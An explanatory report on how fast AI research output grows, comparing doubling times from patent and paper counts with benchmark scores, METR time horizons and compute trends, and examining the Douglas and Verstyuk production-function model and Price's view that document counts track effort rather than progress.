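# How fast AI research output grows, as measured by patents, publications and benchmark scores

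## What is counted, and how a growth rate is fitted

Researchers measure how fast artificial intelligence (AI) research is growing by counting patents and papers or by tracking AI systems' scores on standard tests, and the results differ widely. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubles every ten years, while their test-based measures double in 2.5 to 3 years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks a system's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on whether the series starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024.

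Forecasters call such a series an indicator. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) defines an indicator as a variable with data from which one can extrapolate a trend. In 1995, for example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. This report covers output indicators, which are series taken to show how much AI research has produced. There are four main kinds.

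### Patents, papers, scores and indices

A patent begins as an application, which the patent office normally publishes about eighteen months after the first filing. If the examiners accept the invention as new, the office grants the patent, often years later. An inventor who wants protection in several countries files in each, and the filings for one invention make up a family. An invention filed in three countries and approved in two is therefore three applications, two grants and one family. Which of these is counted affects the growth rate as well as the total. If inventors start filing in more countries, applications grow faster than families, even if the number of inventions stays the same. Douglas and Verstyuk took their counts from Espacenet, the European Patent Office's search service, and dated patents by the earliest publication in the family.

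Paper counts measure the number of documents in a collection, and collections differ in what they include. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) compares four databases. Web of Science indexes a selection of sources, Scopus covers more, and Dimensions aims to include as many publications as possible. Microsoft Academic held whatever Bing found on publishers' websites. Authors also post papers to preprint archives such as arXiv, before peer review or without it. In all of these collections, a short workshop note counts the same as a paper that founds a subfield.

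A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which developers score AI systems. The score may be the percentage of images a system labels correctly, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next word), or an Elo rating, which ranks chess programs by their results against one another. The growth series usually follows the state of the art, meaning the best result up to each date, so it can improve or stay flat but never get worse. Many scores also have a maximum. A system at 60% cannot double its score, and once the best systems score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them.

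A composite index merges many benchmarks into one number per date or per system, so it can stay in use longer than any single test. The Aggregate State of the Art in ML (ASOTA) Index of Douglas and Verstyuk chains percentage improvements across thousands of benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a statistical model to place systems and benchmarks on one scale. Such a scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets one model at 130 and a later one at 150 on its mathematics index, which fixes all the other scores. METR's time horizon also pools many tasks, 228 in the 2026 version, but is measured in minutes and hours.

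### Rates and doubling times

The simplest growth rate is the change in a count from one year to the next, divided by the earlier year's count. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) uses this rate for AI patents. Such rates vary a lot from year to year, and a plain average of them is misleading. For example, a count that rises 100% and then falls 50% has an average growth rate of 25% a year, even though it ends where it started.

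The compound annual rate, g, avoids this. It is the one constant percentage that would carry the series from its start to its end, so that each year's value is (1 + g) times the last. The continuous rate, b, describes the same growth as if it went on at every instant: y(t) = y₀·e^(bt), where y₀ is the starting value, t the time in years and e about 2.718. The doubling time, T, follows from either rate:

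- g = e^b − 1, and b = ln(1 + g)
- T = ln 2 / b = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)
- g = 2^(1/T) − 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At slow rates g and b hardly differ. A doubling time of ten years means b = 0.069 and g = 7.2%. At fast rates they differ widely. A doubling time of 89 days means b = 2.84, while g is roughly 1,600%, a seventeenfold increase in a year. Reporting "the growth rate" of a fast series without saying whether it is b or g can mislead readers, because one can be several times the other.

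### Fitting a line to an invented series

Suppose a small field publishes the following numbers of papers.

| Year | Papers that year | Natural logarithm | Papers to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.605 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 4.868 | 230 |
| 2 | 140 | 4.942 | 370 |
| 3 | 190 | 5.247 | 560 |
| 4 | 300 | 5.704 | 860 |
| 5 | 320 | 5.768 | 1,180 |

Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, ln y = ln y₀ + bt, whose slope b is the continuous growth rate. The standard way to fit the line is least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. This method calculates the slope by multiplying each year's distance from the average year (2.5) by the distance of that year's logarithm from the average logarithm, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances in years. Here the slope is 4.315 / 17.5 = 0.247. The compound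 rate is then e^0.247 − 1, or 28% a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.247, or 2.8 years. Most of the doubling times in the literature come from some version of this calculation, which is called a log-linear fit.

A constant proportional error does not affect the fitted growth rate. If the database misses half the papers every year, each logarithm drops by the same amount, so the line moves down but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found much the same in real data. METR treats its estimate of how long a human needs for each task as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for error in those estimates, the time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that changes along the series does affect the slope. ErnestScribbler could not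 rule out such an error, because METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

Endpoints matter more. Comparing only the first and last years gives a doubling time of 3.0 years, and stopping a year earlier gives 2.5. The fit uses every point, but the outermost ones still have the most leverage, and in document counts the newest point is often the least complete. If the database has so far indexed only 250 of the 320 papers from year 5, the fitted doubling time rises from 2.8 years to 3.3. Bornmann and Mutz (2014) found an extreme case in *Growth rates of modern science*, where they counted the references in recent papers by the year of the cited work. The curve turned down at the end because the newest work had not yet had time to attract citations.

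The choice of window can change the answer even more. Years 0 to 2 of the invented series give a doubling time of 4.1 years, and years 2 to 5 give 2.4. METR's three figures also differ because they come from one method with three starting dates (the longest window uses older estimates for the models before 2023). A shorter doubling time in a later window may mean that growth has sped up, or only that a few points happened to make the fitted line steeper, and the slope alone doesn't show which.

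A growth rate can be fitted to the flow, which is what each year adds, or to the stock, which is everything accumulated so far (the last column of the table). Fitted in the same way, the stock doubles every 1.5 years, nearly twice as fast as the flow. Most of that speed comes from starting the count at zero. If the field already had 1,000 papers before year 0, the stock would take 5.1 years to double with the same yearly additions. The two growth rates converge only after the flow has grown at a steady rate for a long time.

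Published work uses both flows and stocks. Bornmann and Mutz fitted annual numbers of publications, while Bornmann and colleagues fitted cumulative numbers, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable, even though the papers share a main title and two authors. Douglas and Verstyuk compare annual flows of papers and patents with benchmark levels reached by a given date, which behave more like a stock. This difference probably explains little of the gap between doubling times of ten years and three, because after five decades of steady doubling every ten years, a stock of papers would be growing at almost the same rate as the flow.

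Confusing annual output with the cumulative total can badly distort a growth rate. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, calculated the "relative growth rate" of AI papers by subtracting the logarithm of each year's output from the logarithm of the cumulative total in the same year, and got doubling times of under half a year. That difference measures only how many years' worth of current output have accumulated. By the same formula, a field that published 100 papers every year, and so did not grow, would have a doubling time of 0.3 years in its tenth year.

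### Competing curves

A log-linear fit assumes exponential growth and gives a doubling time even when growth is not exponential, so analysts compare it with other curves.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The same amount is added every year, so the percentage rate keeps falling |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(bt) | The percentage rate is constant and the doubling time never changes |
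| Logistic | y = C / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))) | Growth is nearly exponential at first, passes half of the ceiling C at date m, then slows towards C |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + c / (t₀ − t) | Growth keeps speeding up, and y becomes infinite at the date t₀ |
| Piecewise | ln y = a + b₁t until date k; ln y = a + b₁k + b₂(t − k) afterwards | Growth is exponential throughout, but the rate changes from b₁ to b₂ at the breakpoint k |

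When a = 0, each doubling on the hyperbolic curve takes half as long as the one before, so the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Nobody expects a real series to do that, and the curve is used only to describe acceleration over the years observed.

The logistic curve causes more trouble in practice because its early stretch is almost the same as an exponential. Its percentage growth rate at any moment is b(1 − y/C), so when a series has reached a tenth of its ceiling C, its rate has fallen by only a tenth, and ordinary noise hides a change that small. The data can't determine the ceiling until growth has clearly slowed.

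The name of a trend depends on what is plotted on the vertical axis. Epoch AI fits its curves to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a "linear" trend means the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. An "exponential" trend means double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

### Why a high R-squared proves little

The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of a series' variation that a fitted curve accounts for, from 0 to 1. The log-linear fit to the invented paper counts has an R-squared of 0.96. But a straight line fitted to the raw counts has an R-squared of 0.92, so the 0.96 is not strong evidence that growth is exponential. The two curves are hard to tell apart over six years, but by year 10 the line reaches about 550 papers a year and the exponential about 1,140.

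This is because most of the variation in a series with a strong trend is the trend itself. Any curve that also rises will capture most of it, and so will any other rising series, related or not. For example, if a sapling measured 60, 85, 110, 150, 175 and 200 centimetres in the same six years, a regression of the paper counts on its height would give an R-squared of 0.92. Statisticians call this spurious regression. A simple check is to compare the yearly changes instead of the levels, which lowers R-squared to 0.01 here.

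METR's R-squared of 0.98 for its exponential trend does not rule out other curves. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading systems and put its inflection point, after which yearly gains shrink, in June 2025. This does not prove a plateau, and they do not claim it does. They judged the curve on the same points they had used to fit it. They also minimised errors in raw time, where the longest horizons carry the most weight, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of time.

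R-squared is also a poor guide for choosing breakpoints, because an extra segment can only raise it. Bornmann and Mutz kept adding segments until the gain in R-squared became small. Bornmann and colleagues used a stricter criterion that penalizes each added parameter, but they set aside the correlation between successive years' errors because R-squared exceeded 0.99. This is a weak reason, since trending data would give a high R-squared anyway, and correlated errors typically make a fitted rate look more certain than it is.

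Predicting data that the fit has not used is a harder test. Fitted to years 0 to 3 of the invented series, the straight line predicts 210 and 238 papers for the next two years, and the exponential predicts 225 and 275. The actual counts are 300 and 320. Both predictions are too low, though the exponential is closer, and the R-squared values on the first four years (0.93 for the line and 0.96 for the exponential) did not indicate this.

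Epoch AI does this systematically. Its analysts fit eight candidate curves to the early part of a series, measure the prediction errors on later data, add one observation, and repeat. Before comparing the curves, they chose errors within six months as the main measure. Because there were so few systems, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A curve that predicts best over six months may also fail over five years.

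### Three views of the gap

Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers, patents and benchmark results as rough measures of one underlying rate of research output, which is determined by computing power and the number of researchers together. A rival view is that document counts track the effort people put into writing and filing, and carry little information about how far the technology has advanced. A third view is that a growth rate depends on the scale chosen to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

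## The case for one shared growth rate

If Douglas and Verstyuk are right that one underlying rate drives papers, patents and benchmark results, all these series should grow at about the same pace over a long period. Anyone who knows how fast computing power and the number of researchers grow could calculate that pace in advance. This is a stronger claim than saying that every series grows exponentially, because the calculated rate could turn out to be wrong.

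Douglas and Verstyuk posted their paper on 29 January 2025. Eleven months later, the economics catalogue EconPapers listed no revised or published version of it and no work that cites it.

### Six measures of output

Two of the series count documents. For papers, Douglas and Verstyuk count every article, conference paper, book and book chapter that Web of Science places in its "artificial intelligence" category. For patents, they search Espacenet for "artificial intelligence" and use the ten leading patent classes in the results. Both counts include work from any country.

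The other four measure performance. Penn Treebank is a collection of English text used to test how well language models predict the next word. Perplexity on this test falls as models improve, so Douglas and Verstyuk convert it into a score between 0 and 1 that rises. These results run from 2014 to 2021. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and the score is top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right label is among a system's five best guesses. Douglas and Verstyuk combine results from the annual ImageNet competition, which start in 2010, with later records up to 2023.

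For chess, they use the Elo rating of the best program at the end of each year, as listed by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. A 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one, and the odds double with about every 120 points. Because the rating is already logarithmic, they do not take its logarithm.

The ASOTA Index is much broader. It pools 8,858 task-dataset pairs from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results from published research. The index rises when systems beat earlier records and when new benchmarks appear, and it gives more weight to benchmarks with more entries. It begins in 2009, when the number of pairs reached 50.

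### Computing power and headcount

To measure computing power, Douglas and Verstyuk start with official US figures for yearly investment in computers and related equipment. They divide each year's spending by the price of one unit of computing speed, which they take from a list of historical hardware costs on Wikipedia. The result is the amount of new computing speed, I, in operations per second. They then add up these purchases over time and subtract what wears out or becomes obsolete:

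K(t) = (1 − δ)·K(t−1) + (1 − δ/2)·I(t)

Here K is the stock of computing power and δ is its yearly depreciation rate. New machines lose only half a year's depreciation, because firms buy them, on average, in the middle of the year. For example, if last year's stock was 100 units, depreciation is 30% and firms buy another 80 units, the new stock is 70 + 68 = 138 units.

Nearly all the growth in K comes from falling prices. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series, American spending on computers was $103 billion in 2000 and $106 billion in 2017, and it stayed between about $80 billion and $106 billion in the years between. By 2017, firms were getting much more computing speed for roughly the same amount of money.

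The second input, L, is the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists in US census data from 1970 to 2022. This group grew faster than the American workforce, though its growth was much slower after 2000. Using a headcount assumes that everyone in the group is equally productive. Douglas and Verstyuk defend this assumption by noting that pay in these jobs has kept a steady premium over average pay since 1970, which suggests that these workers' average skill has not changed much relative to everybody else's.

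Neither input is specific to AI. The computing stock includes office computers, and most computer systems analysts do no AI research. If AI research uses a constant fraction of computing power, counting all computing power overstates the input by a constant factor, which does not affect the growth rate. The same is true of measuring only American inputs while counting the whole world's papers, if the American share is constant. But if either share changes over time, the calculated growth rate is wrong.

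### An exponent taken from payrolls

A production function is a formula that gives output as a function of inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk use the one that Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas introduced in 1928, which is still the standard choice for long-run economic growth:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output and A is productivity, or how much output a given combination of inputs yields. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to computing power. With their value of α = 0.20, 1% more computing power gives 0.2% more output, and 1% more researchers gives 0.8% more. Doubling computing power alone raises output by only 15%, since 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. Doubling the number of researchers alone raises it by 74%, and doubling both inputs doubles output.

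Economists have known since the 1940s that estimating α by fitting the formula to past data on inputs and outputs gives misleading answers. Managers hire more people and buy more machines when research is going well, so inputs depend partly on productivity, and the fit cannot separate their effects on output.

Douglas and Verstyuk therefore infer α from what firms pay. In a competitive market, a firm hires researchers until the last one adds only as much to output as they are paid. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, one more researcher adds (1 − α)·Y/L. If each of the L researchers earns that amount, payroll totals (1 − α)·Y, so its share of output is 1 − α, whatever the size of the firm or the price of computers.

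In 2017, employee compensation in the US scientific research and development industry was about 80% of value added, the value of the industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys from others. This gives α = 0.20, while the same calculation for the whole US economy gives about 0.45.

This calculation uses no data on papers, patents or benchmark results, which is the best thing about the model. Because α largely determines how steeply the predicted output rises, an analyst free to choose it could match almost any steadily growing series. Douglas and Verstyuk fixed α before comparing the model with the data.

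The value itself is less certain. It comes from a single year because changes in how statisticians define industries make earlier figures hard to compare. It also counts everything that does not go to employees, including the cost of energy, as computing power's share, so they regard 0.20 as an upper bound. Estimates from inside the AI industry can be quite different. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites one for OpenAI in which both inputs have exponents of at least about a third.

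### How well one line fits six series

In logarithms the model is a sum: ln Y = ln A + 0.2·ln K + 0.8·ln L. The last two terms come from the input data, which leaves only the average of ln A to estimate for each output. This average is an intercept, so it moves the predicted line up or down to pass through the middle of the data without changing its slope.

Douglas and Verstyuk report these fits:

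| Output | Source | Observations | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Web of Science | 26 | 0.88 |
| Patents | Espacenet | 25 | 0.93 |
| ASOTA Index | Papers With Code | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling | Penn Treebank | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification | ImageNet | 12 | 0.66 |
| Chess | Swedish Chess Computer Association | 22 | 0.79 |

R-squared is more informative here than it usually is for a rising series, because Douglas and Verstyuk fixed the slope beforehand. A prediction with a badly wrong slope can do worse than a flat line at the average, which makes R-squared negative. For example, if output grew in proportion to computing power, as people often assume, it would double every two years. Against a series that doubles every ten years, that prediction would have an R-squared of −15 even if the data had no noise. The model with α = 0.20 does clearly better than that.

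The shared growth rate could still be far off. For a noiseless exponential series, a prediction that rises at half the true rate has an R-squared of 0.75, because it misses half of each deviation from the average and R-squared is one minus the square of that half. The R-squared values for the ASOTA Index, language modelling and chess are all close to 0.75, so they are compatible with a model whose growth rate is only about half of what these benchmarks show.

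The prediction errors also differ by type of measure. Papers and patents are mostly above the predictions in the earlier years and below them in the last decade, while the benchmark measures, especially chess, show the opposite. The predicted line is therefore too steep for papers and patents and too flat for benchmarks. If six noisy measures shared one growth rate, their errors should not differ by type in this way.

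The data cover less history than "five decades" suggests. Douglas and Verstyuk use one observation per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards. With a headcount that runs from 1970 to 2022, the 26 observations for papers would include only three from before 2000, in 1970, 1980 and 1990. A slump of a few years could easily go unnoticed between observations so far apart. This may be why, as Douglas and Verstyuk remark, the "AI winters", the periods of low funding and disappointment in the 1970s and again from 1987, do not stand out as exceptions to the model. They acknowledge that several decades of yearly data, in which each year resembles the last, make a small sample, and give this as a reason for keeping the model simple.

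### The five-to-one argument

The model also gives a quick explanation for why AI research output grows about five times more slowly than computing power, even if computing power drives the research. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and the computing speed that a dollar buys has grown at roughly the same pace. Papers and patents take about ten years to double.

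The answer is in the exponent. If K doubles every two years, then K = K₀·2^(t/2), and

K^0.2 = K₀^0.2·2^(t/10)

which doubles every ten years. An exponent of one fifth makes the doubling time five times as long. Had Douglas and Verstyuk used the economy-wide value of 0.45, the same step would have given 4.4 years. An accounting ratio from the research industry thus predicts the growth of two document counts that played no part in producing it.

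This calculation leaves out the researchers, however. It gives ten years only if the headcount and productivity both stay flat. With constant productivity, the continuous growth rates add up as follows:

growth of output = 0.2 × growth of computing power + 0.8 × growth of headcount

Computing power that doubles every two years has a continuous growth rate of 0.347, and a fifth of this contributes 0.069 to output growth. If the number of researchers grows at a continuous rate of 3% a year, it adds 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. Output then grows at 0.093 a year and doubles in about 7.4 years. The doubling time is 9.0 years if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, and 6.3 years if it grows by 5%. If the number of researchers doubled every eight years, it would contribute as much to output growth as Moore's law does.

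Leaving the researchers out is odd, because Douglas and Verstyuk call their importance the most underappreciated point of the model. The shortcut doesn't affect the fits in the table, which use the actual headcount, but it does affect the claim that the model explains the ratio of five to one. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, output doubles every ten years only if something else slows its growth. For example, computing power might double every 3.1 years instead of every two, and Douglas and Verstyuk do find signs of a slowdown in recent hardware prices. Alternatively, productivity might fall by about 2.4% a year, so that the same people and machines produce half as much after 29 years.

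The model seems to predict somewhat faster growth than the document counts show. A prediction that doubles every 7.4 years, compared with a noiseless series that doubles every ten, has an R-squared of 0.88, the same as the reported figure for papers. The match may be a coincidence, since real data have noise and the inputs did not grow at constant rates. But the early paper counts are above the predicted line and the late ones are below it, which also suggests that the predicted growth is too fast.

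### Where the series disagree

Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures. The main difficulty for a single rate is that Douglas and Verstyuk report a doubling time of ten years for papers and patents, compared with 2.5 to 3 years for the ASOTA Index and chess ratings, but the ten-year figure describes the full period.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different periods. The document series go back to the 1970s, while most of the benchmark data are from after 2009. Patents grow as fast as benchmarks when both are measured over recent years, so AI research as a whole may have sped up, and the longer average hides it. If so, there is still a shared growth rate, but it has risen over time.

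The change would have to be large. A quantity that doubles every ten years doubles five times in five decades. If patents doubled every 2.5 to 3 years in the last decade of the five, that decade would account for three or four of the doublings, leaving one or two for the previous forty years. This is a rough estimate, because a fitted rate need not match the change from the first year to the last, but a ten-year doubling time seems unlikely to describe patent growth well in either period.

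Douglas and Verstyuk offer several explanations for the gap, including that the measures differ in kind. Scores on Penn Treebank and ImageNet have a maximum, Elo ratings compare programs only with one another, and the ASOTA Index keeps growing as researchers add new tasks. A maximum slows growth as scores approach it, so it cannot explain why benchmark measures grow faster than papers. The constant supply of new tasks might explain it, at least for the ASOTA Index.

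They also suggest that better software helps benchmark scores more than it helps people write papers. Halving the computation needed to run a model has the same effect on its scores as doubling the hardware. If hardware doubles every two years and headcount stays flat, software would have to cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.8 every year for benchmark measures to double every 2.5 to 3 years.

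That is a plausible figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly improvement at 2 to 6 times. But much of this improvement comes from better AI methods, which are a product of AI research. Douglas and Verstyuk mean only efficiency gains unrelated to AI, which must be smaller. Counting the rest as an input would make the model circular, because AI progress would be used to explain AI progress.

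### The rising share of computing used for AI

Their most important explanation is that AI research has used a growing share of all computing power. As evidence, they compare the revenue of NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, with total US investment in computer equipment. The ratio was close to zero in 1996, 1% in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

The ratio has since risen much further. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025 and $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026. These are equal to 73% and 80% of American computer investment in 2024 and 2025, based on U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures. In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was $96.2 billion, about 95% of American firms' quarterly investment in computers in the spring, according to the Bureau. The ratio is not a true share and could pass 100%, because NVIDIA sells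 chips worldwide and some of them go into gaming computers. Still, it shows that AI has gone from a small part of the computing market to a very large one.

Even so, with an exponent of 0.2, a rising share has only a modest effect. The ratio rose sixfold from 2010 to 2022, doubling every 4.6 years. If total computing power doubled every two years over the same period, the part used for AI doubled about every 17 months, and output would double in 7.0 years. That is faster than ten years but much slower than three.

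Douglas and Verstyuk note that this kind of growth also has a limit, because a share cannot exceed 100%. The limit is tighter than they suggest. If AI's share of computing rose from 3% to 100%, output would only about double, since 33^0.2 is about 2. The true share in 2010 was probably well below 3%, because NVIDIA then sold most of its chips for graphics, so there was more room to grow. But even a thousandfold increase in the share would double output only twice.

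To get a bigger effect, Douglas and Verstyuk turn to data on how much computation developers use to train individual AI systems. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that training computation for 123 milestone systems doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. If the stock of computing power used for AI had grown at the second rate, output would have doubled every 5 × 6 = 30 months, or 2.5 years. That rate fits the ASOTA Index very well and would also bring the model closer to the other benchmarks and to patents, but it makes the fit to papers worse, as Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge.

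The 2.5-year doubling time for output depends on which AI systems are included. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute has doubled every 4 to 9 months since 2010, which implies that output doubles every 1.7 to 3.8 years. For the very large models that companies began training in late 2015, they found a compute doubling time of about 10 months, which implies 4.2 years for output. They are not confident that these models form a separate trend, and the slower rate may be noise.

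A more basic problem is that these figures measure the computation used to train a single system, not the total available to AI research. A company can increase the former by putting more of its existing chips to work on one model, or by training the model for longer, without adding to the total. If the total had doubled every 6 months for twelve years, it would have doubled 24 times, while Moore's law accounts for only 6 doublings. AI's share of all computing would have had to rise about 260,000-fold to supply the other 18. Since a share can't exceed 100%, AI's share could not have been above 0.0004% in 2010. The total very likely grew faster than Moore's law but more slowly than the computation used in individual training runs.

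Douglas and Verstyuk call a better estimate of the computing power used for AI research an important open question. Newer data come closer to providing that estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has doubled every 9 months since 2024, more slowly than during the rush to buy chips in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in computing power at about 5 times a year for the models that need the most training.

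The table shows what each of these rates would mean for output, with α = 0.20 and a flat headcount.

| Measure of computing power | Doubling time | Implied doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| All computing, at the pace of Moore's law | 24 months | 10 years |
| The same, with AI's share rising like NVIDIA's ratio in 2010–2022 | 17 months | 7.0 years |
| Very large models, 2015–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 10 months | 4.2 years |
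| AI capacity added each quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7.6 months | 3.2 years |
| Milestone systems, 2010–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Models with the most training computation (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 5.2 months | 2.2 years |

The world stock is the closest match to what the model requires, and its 3.2 years is not far from the 2.5 to 3 years that Douglas and Verstyuk found for benchmarks. But the stock includes much computing power that runs finished AI products or recommends posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the stock at the end of 2025. We also can't infer from a 2025 figure how fast the stock grew between 2010 and 2022, when most of the benchmark results fall.

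Chess fits this explanation poorly. The ratings begin well before the current period of AI, and the early programs did not use machine learning. If ratings were already rising quickly then, a surge in AI computing after 2010 cannot be the reason.

Better data on computing power would still not close the gap with papers. In the model, all six outputs share the same computing power, researchers and exponent in any given year and differ only in productivity, A, so faster growth in computing power speeds up every output equally. It can explain why patents grew faster after 2012, but not why papers and benchmarks grew at different rates in the same years. Suppose AI's computing power doubled every 6 months and papers still doubled only every ten years. The number of papers produced from a given amount of computing power and labour would then have to fall by about 19% a year, while the benchmark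 results produced from the same inputs held steady.

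## The case that papers and patents count effort, not progress

The number of AI papers and patents depends on how many researchers there are, how much funding they have, and how strongly employers reward publishing and filing. None of these has to grow at the same rate as AI capabilities, so paper counts and benchmark scores may grow at different rates.

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, made the general form of this argument in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted all papers equally, although some matter far more than others, because this does no harm if the count is only a measure of activity. He thought the number of important results grows more slowly than the number of papers.

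### Different measures, different doubling times

*Little Science, Big Science* lists doubling times for many things that grow exponentially, including these:

| Measure | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Population, number of universities | 50 |
| Gross national product, important discoveries | 20 |
| Scientific journals | 15 |
| Papers in a single specialty, such as X-rays | 10 |
| Overseas telephone calls | 5 |
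| Energy of particle accelerators | 1.5 to 2 |

The radio astronomer Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, gives similar figures for several of these and adds that radio telescope sensitivity has doubled about every three years since 1940. Accelerator energy rose ten-billion-fold in 60 years, doubling every 1.8 years. Scientific instruments improved several times faster than the literature grew, so the gap in growth between AI papers and AI benchmarks is not unusual.

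But the list also poses a problem for the effort view, which explains why the rates differ but doesn't predict which will be higher. Instruments improved faster than the number of journals grew, while important discoveries grew more slowly. Paper counts therefore understate progress if it means better performance and overstate it if it means important discoveries.

### The square-root claim

Price expected important work to grow slowly because a few scientists do most of it. In his 1963 book, he wrote that the number of good scientists grows roughly as the square root of the number of all scientists. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (de Solla Price, 1965) applies the same idea to publications, attributing about half of the literature to a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. In a country with a million publishing scientists, that group would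 be one thousand people, who would account for perhaps 70 to 80% of the important content.

Suppose, then, that important results grow as the square root of all papers. If the number of papers P doubles every ten years, then P = P₀·2^(t/10), and

√P = √P₀·2^(t/20)

so important results double every 20 years. A field with a hundred times as many papers would have only ten times as many important results. This is the same step as in the five-to-one argument of Douglas and Verstyuk, with an exponent of one half instead of one fifth.

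The 1965 paper also contains a more pessimistic conjecture, that the stature of a field's core literature grows only as the logarithm of the number of authors or journals, so exponential growth in either adds the same amount of stature every decade. If a field goes from one million papers to two million in ten years, important work would grow by 7.2% a year if it were proportional to the number of papers, 3.5% under the square-root rule, and about 0.5% if the logarithmic rule applied to papers too. *Plea to publish less* (2022) cites data that resemble the logarithmic case, with exponential growth in papers but only linear growth in ideas. This is weak support, because ideas are much harder to count than papers.

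The square-root claim has a serious problem at large scale. If a million scientists write an average of three papers each in their careers, and one thousand of them write half the papers, each member of that core must write 1,500. In a field of ten thousand scientists with the same average, the core of one hundred would need to write only 150 each. The most productive scientists would have to publish more and more as science grew, which cannot continue for long. Price also guessed the figure of 70 to 80% rather than measuring importance. Important work may well grow more slowly than the literature, but the exponent of one half is not established.

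### Papers grow with people and money

The other half of the argument, that document counts reflect effort, has better evidence. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) reports that the number of authors in physics doubles every 10.4 years, slightly faster than the number of papers. The average physicist's output has therefore stayed flat or fallen a little. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. These scientists put their names on more papers over time but also had more co-authors. After adjusting for this, the study found no overall increase in papers per scientist.

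In more recent data, the number of papers matches research spending more closely. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) compares papers in Web of Science with university research budgets and staff. From 2000 to 2021, the number of papers grew by 5.5% a year, roughly tripling. University research spending also roughly tripled, while the number of researchers only doubled. Since about 2003, a given amount of spending has produced roughly the same number of papers, when each year's papers are compared with spending three years earlier to allow for the time between funding and publication.

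The pattern is even clearer in China, where both papers and university research spending grew by about 15% a year, while the number of researchers grew by 6%.

Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, with little change after 2015. This seems to contradict Fanelli and Larivière, but the ratio is rough because Tijssen and colleagues divide papers from the whole world by university researchers in 47 countries. If other countries or institutions outside universities published a growing share of papers, the ratio would rise even if no researcher wrote more.

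In AI, too, the number of papers has grown along with the number of authors. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that authors submitted AI preprints to arXiv 148 times as fast in 2019 as in 1994. New authors arrived about 175 times as fast as in the 1990s. In 2019, 46,097 people posted their first AI preprint, 29% of all the AI authors in the data since 1993. Some of this growth comes from researchers adopting arXiv, which would raise both numbers. For arXiv as a whole, *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) found that articles and authors both doubled every six years up to 2018.

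Douglas and Verstyuk's production function also makes output depend mostly on researchers, so a link between output and headcount is not enough to refute it. Papers per researcher should stay flat if papers and patents only reflect headcount. If the production function is right, they should rise as each researcher gets more computing power.

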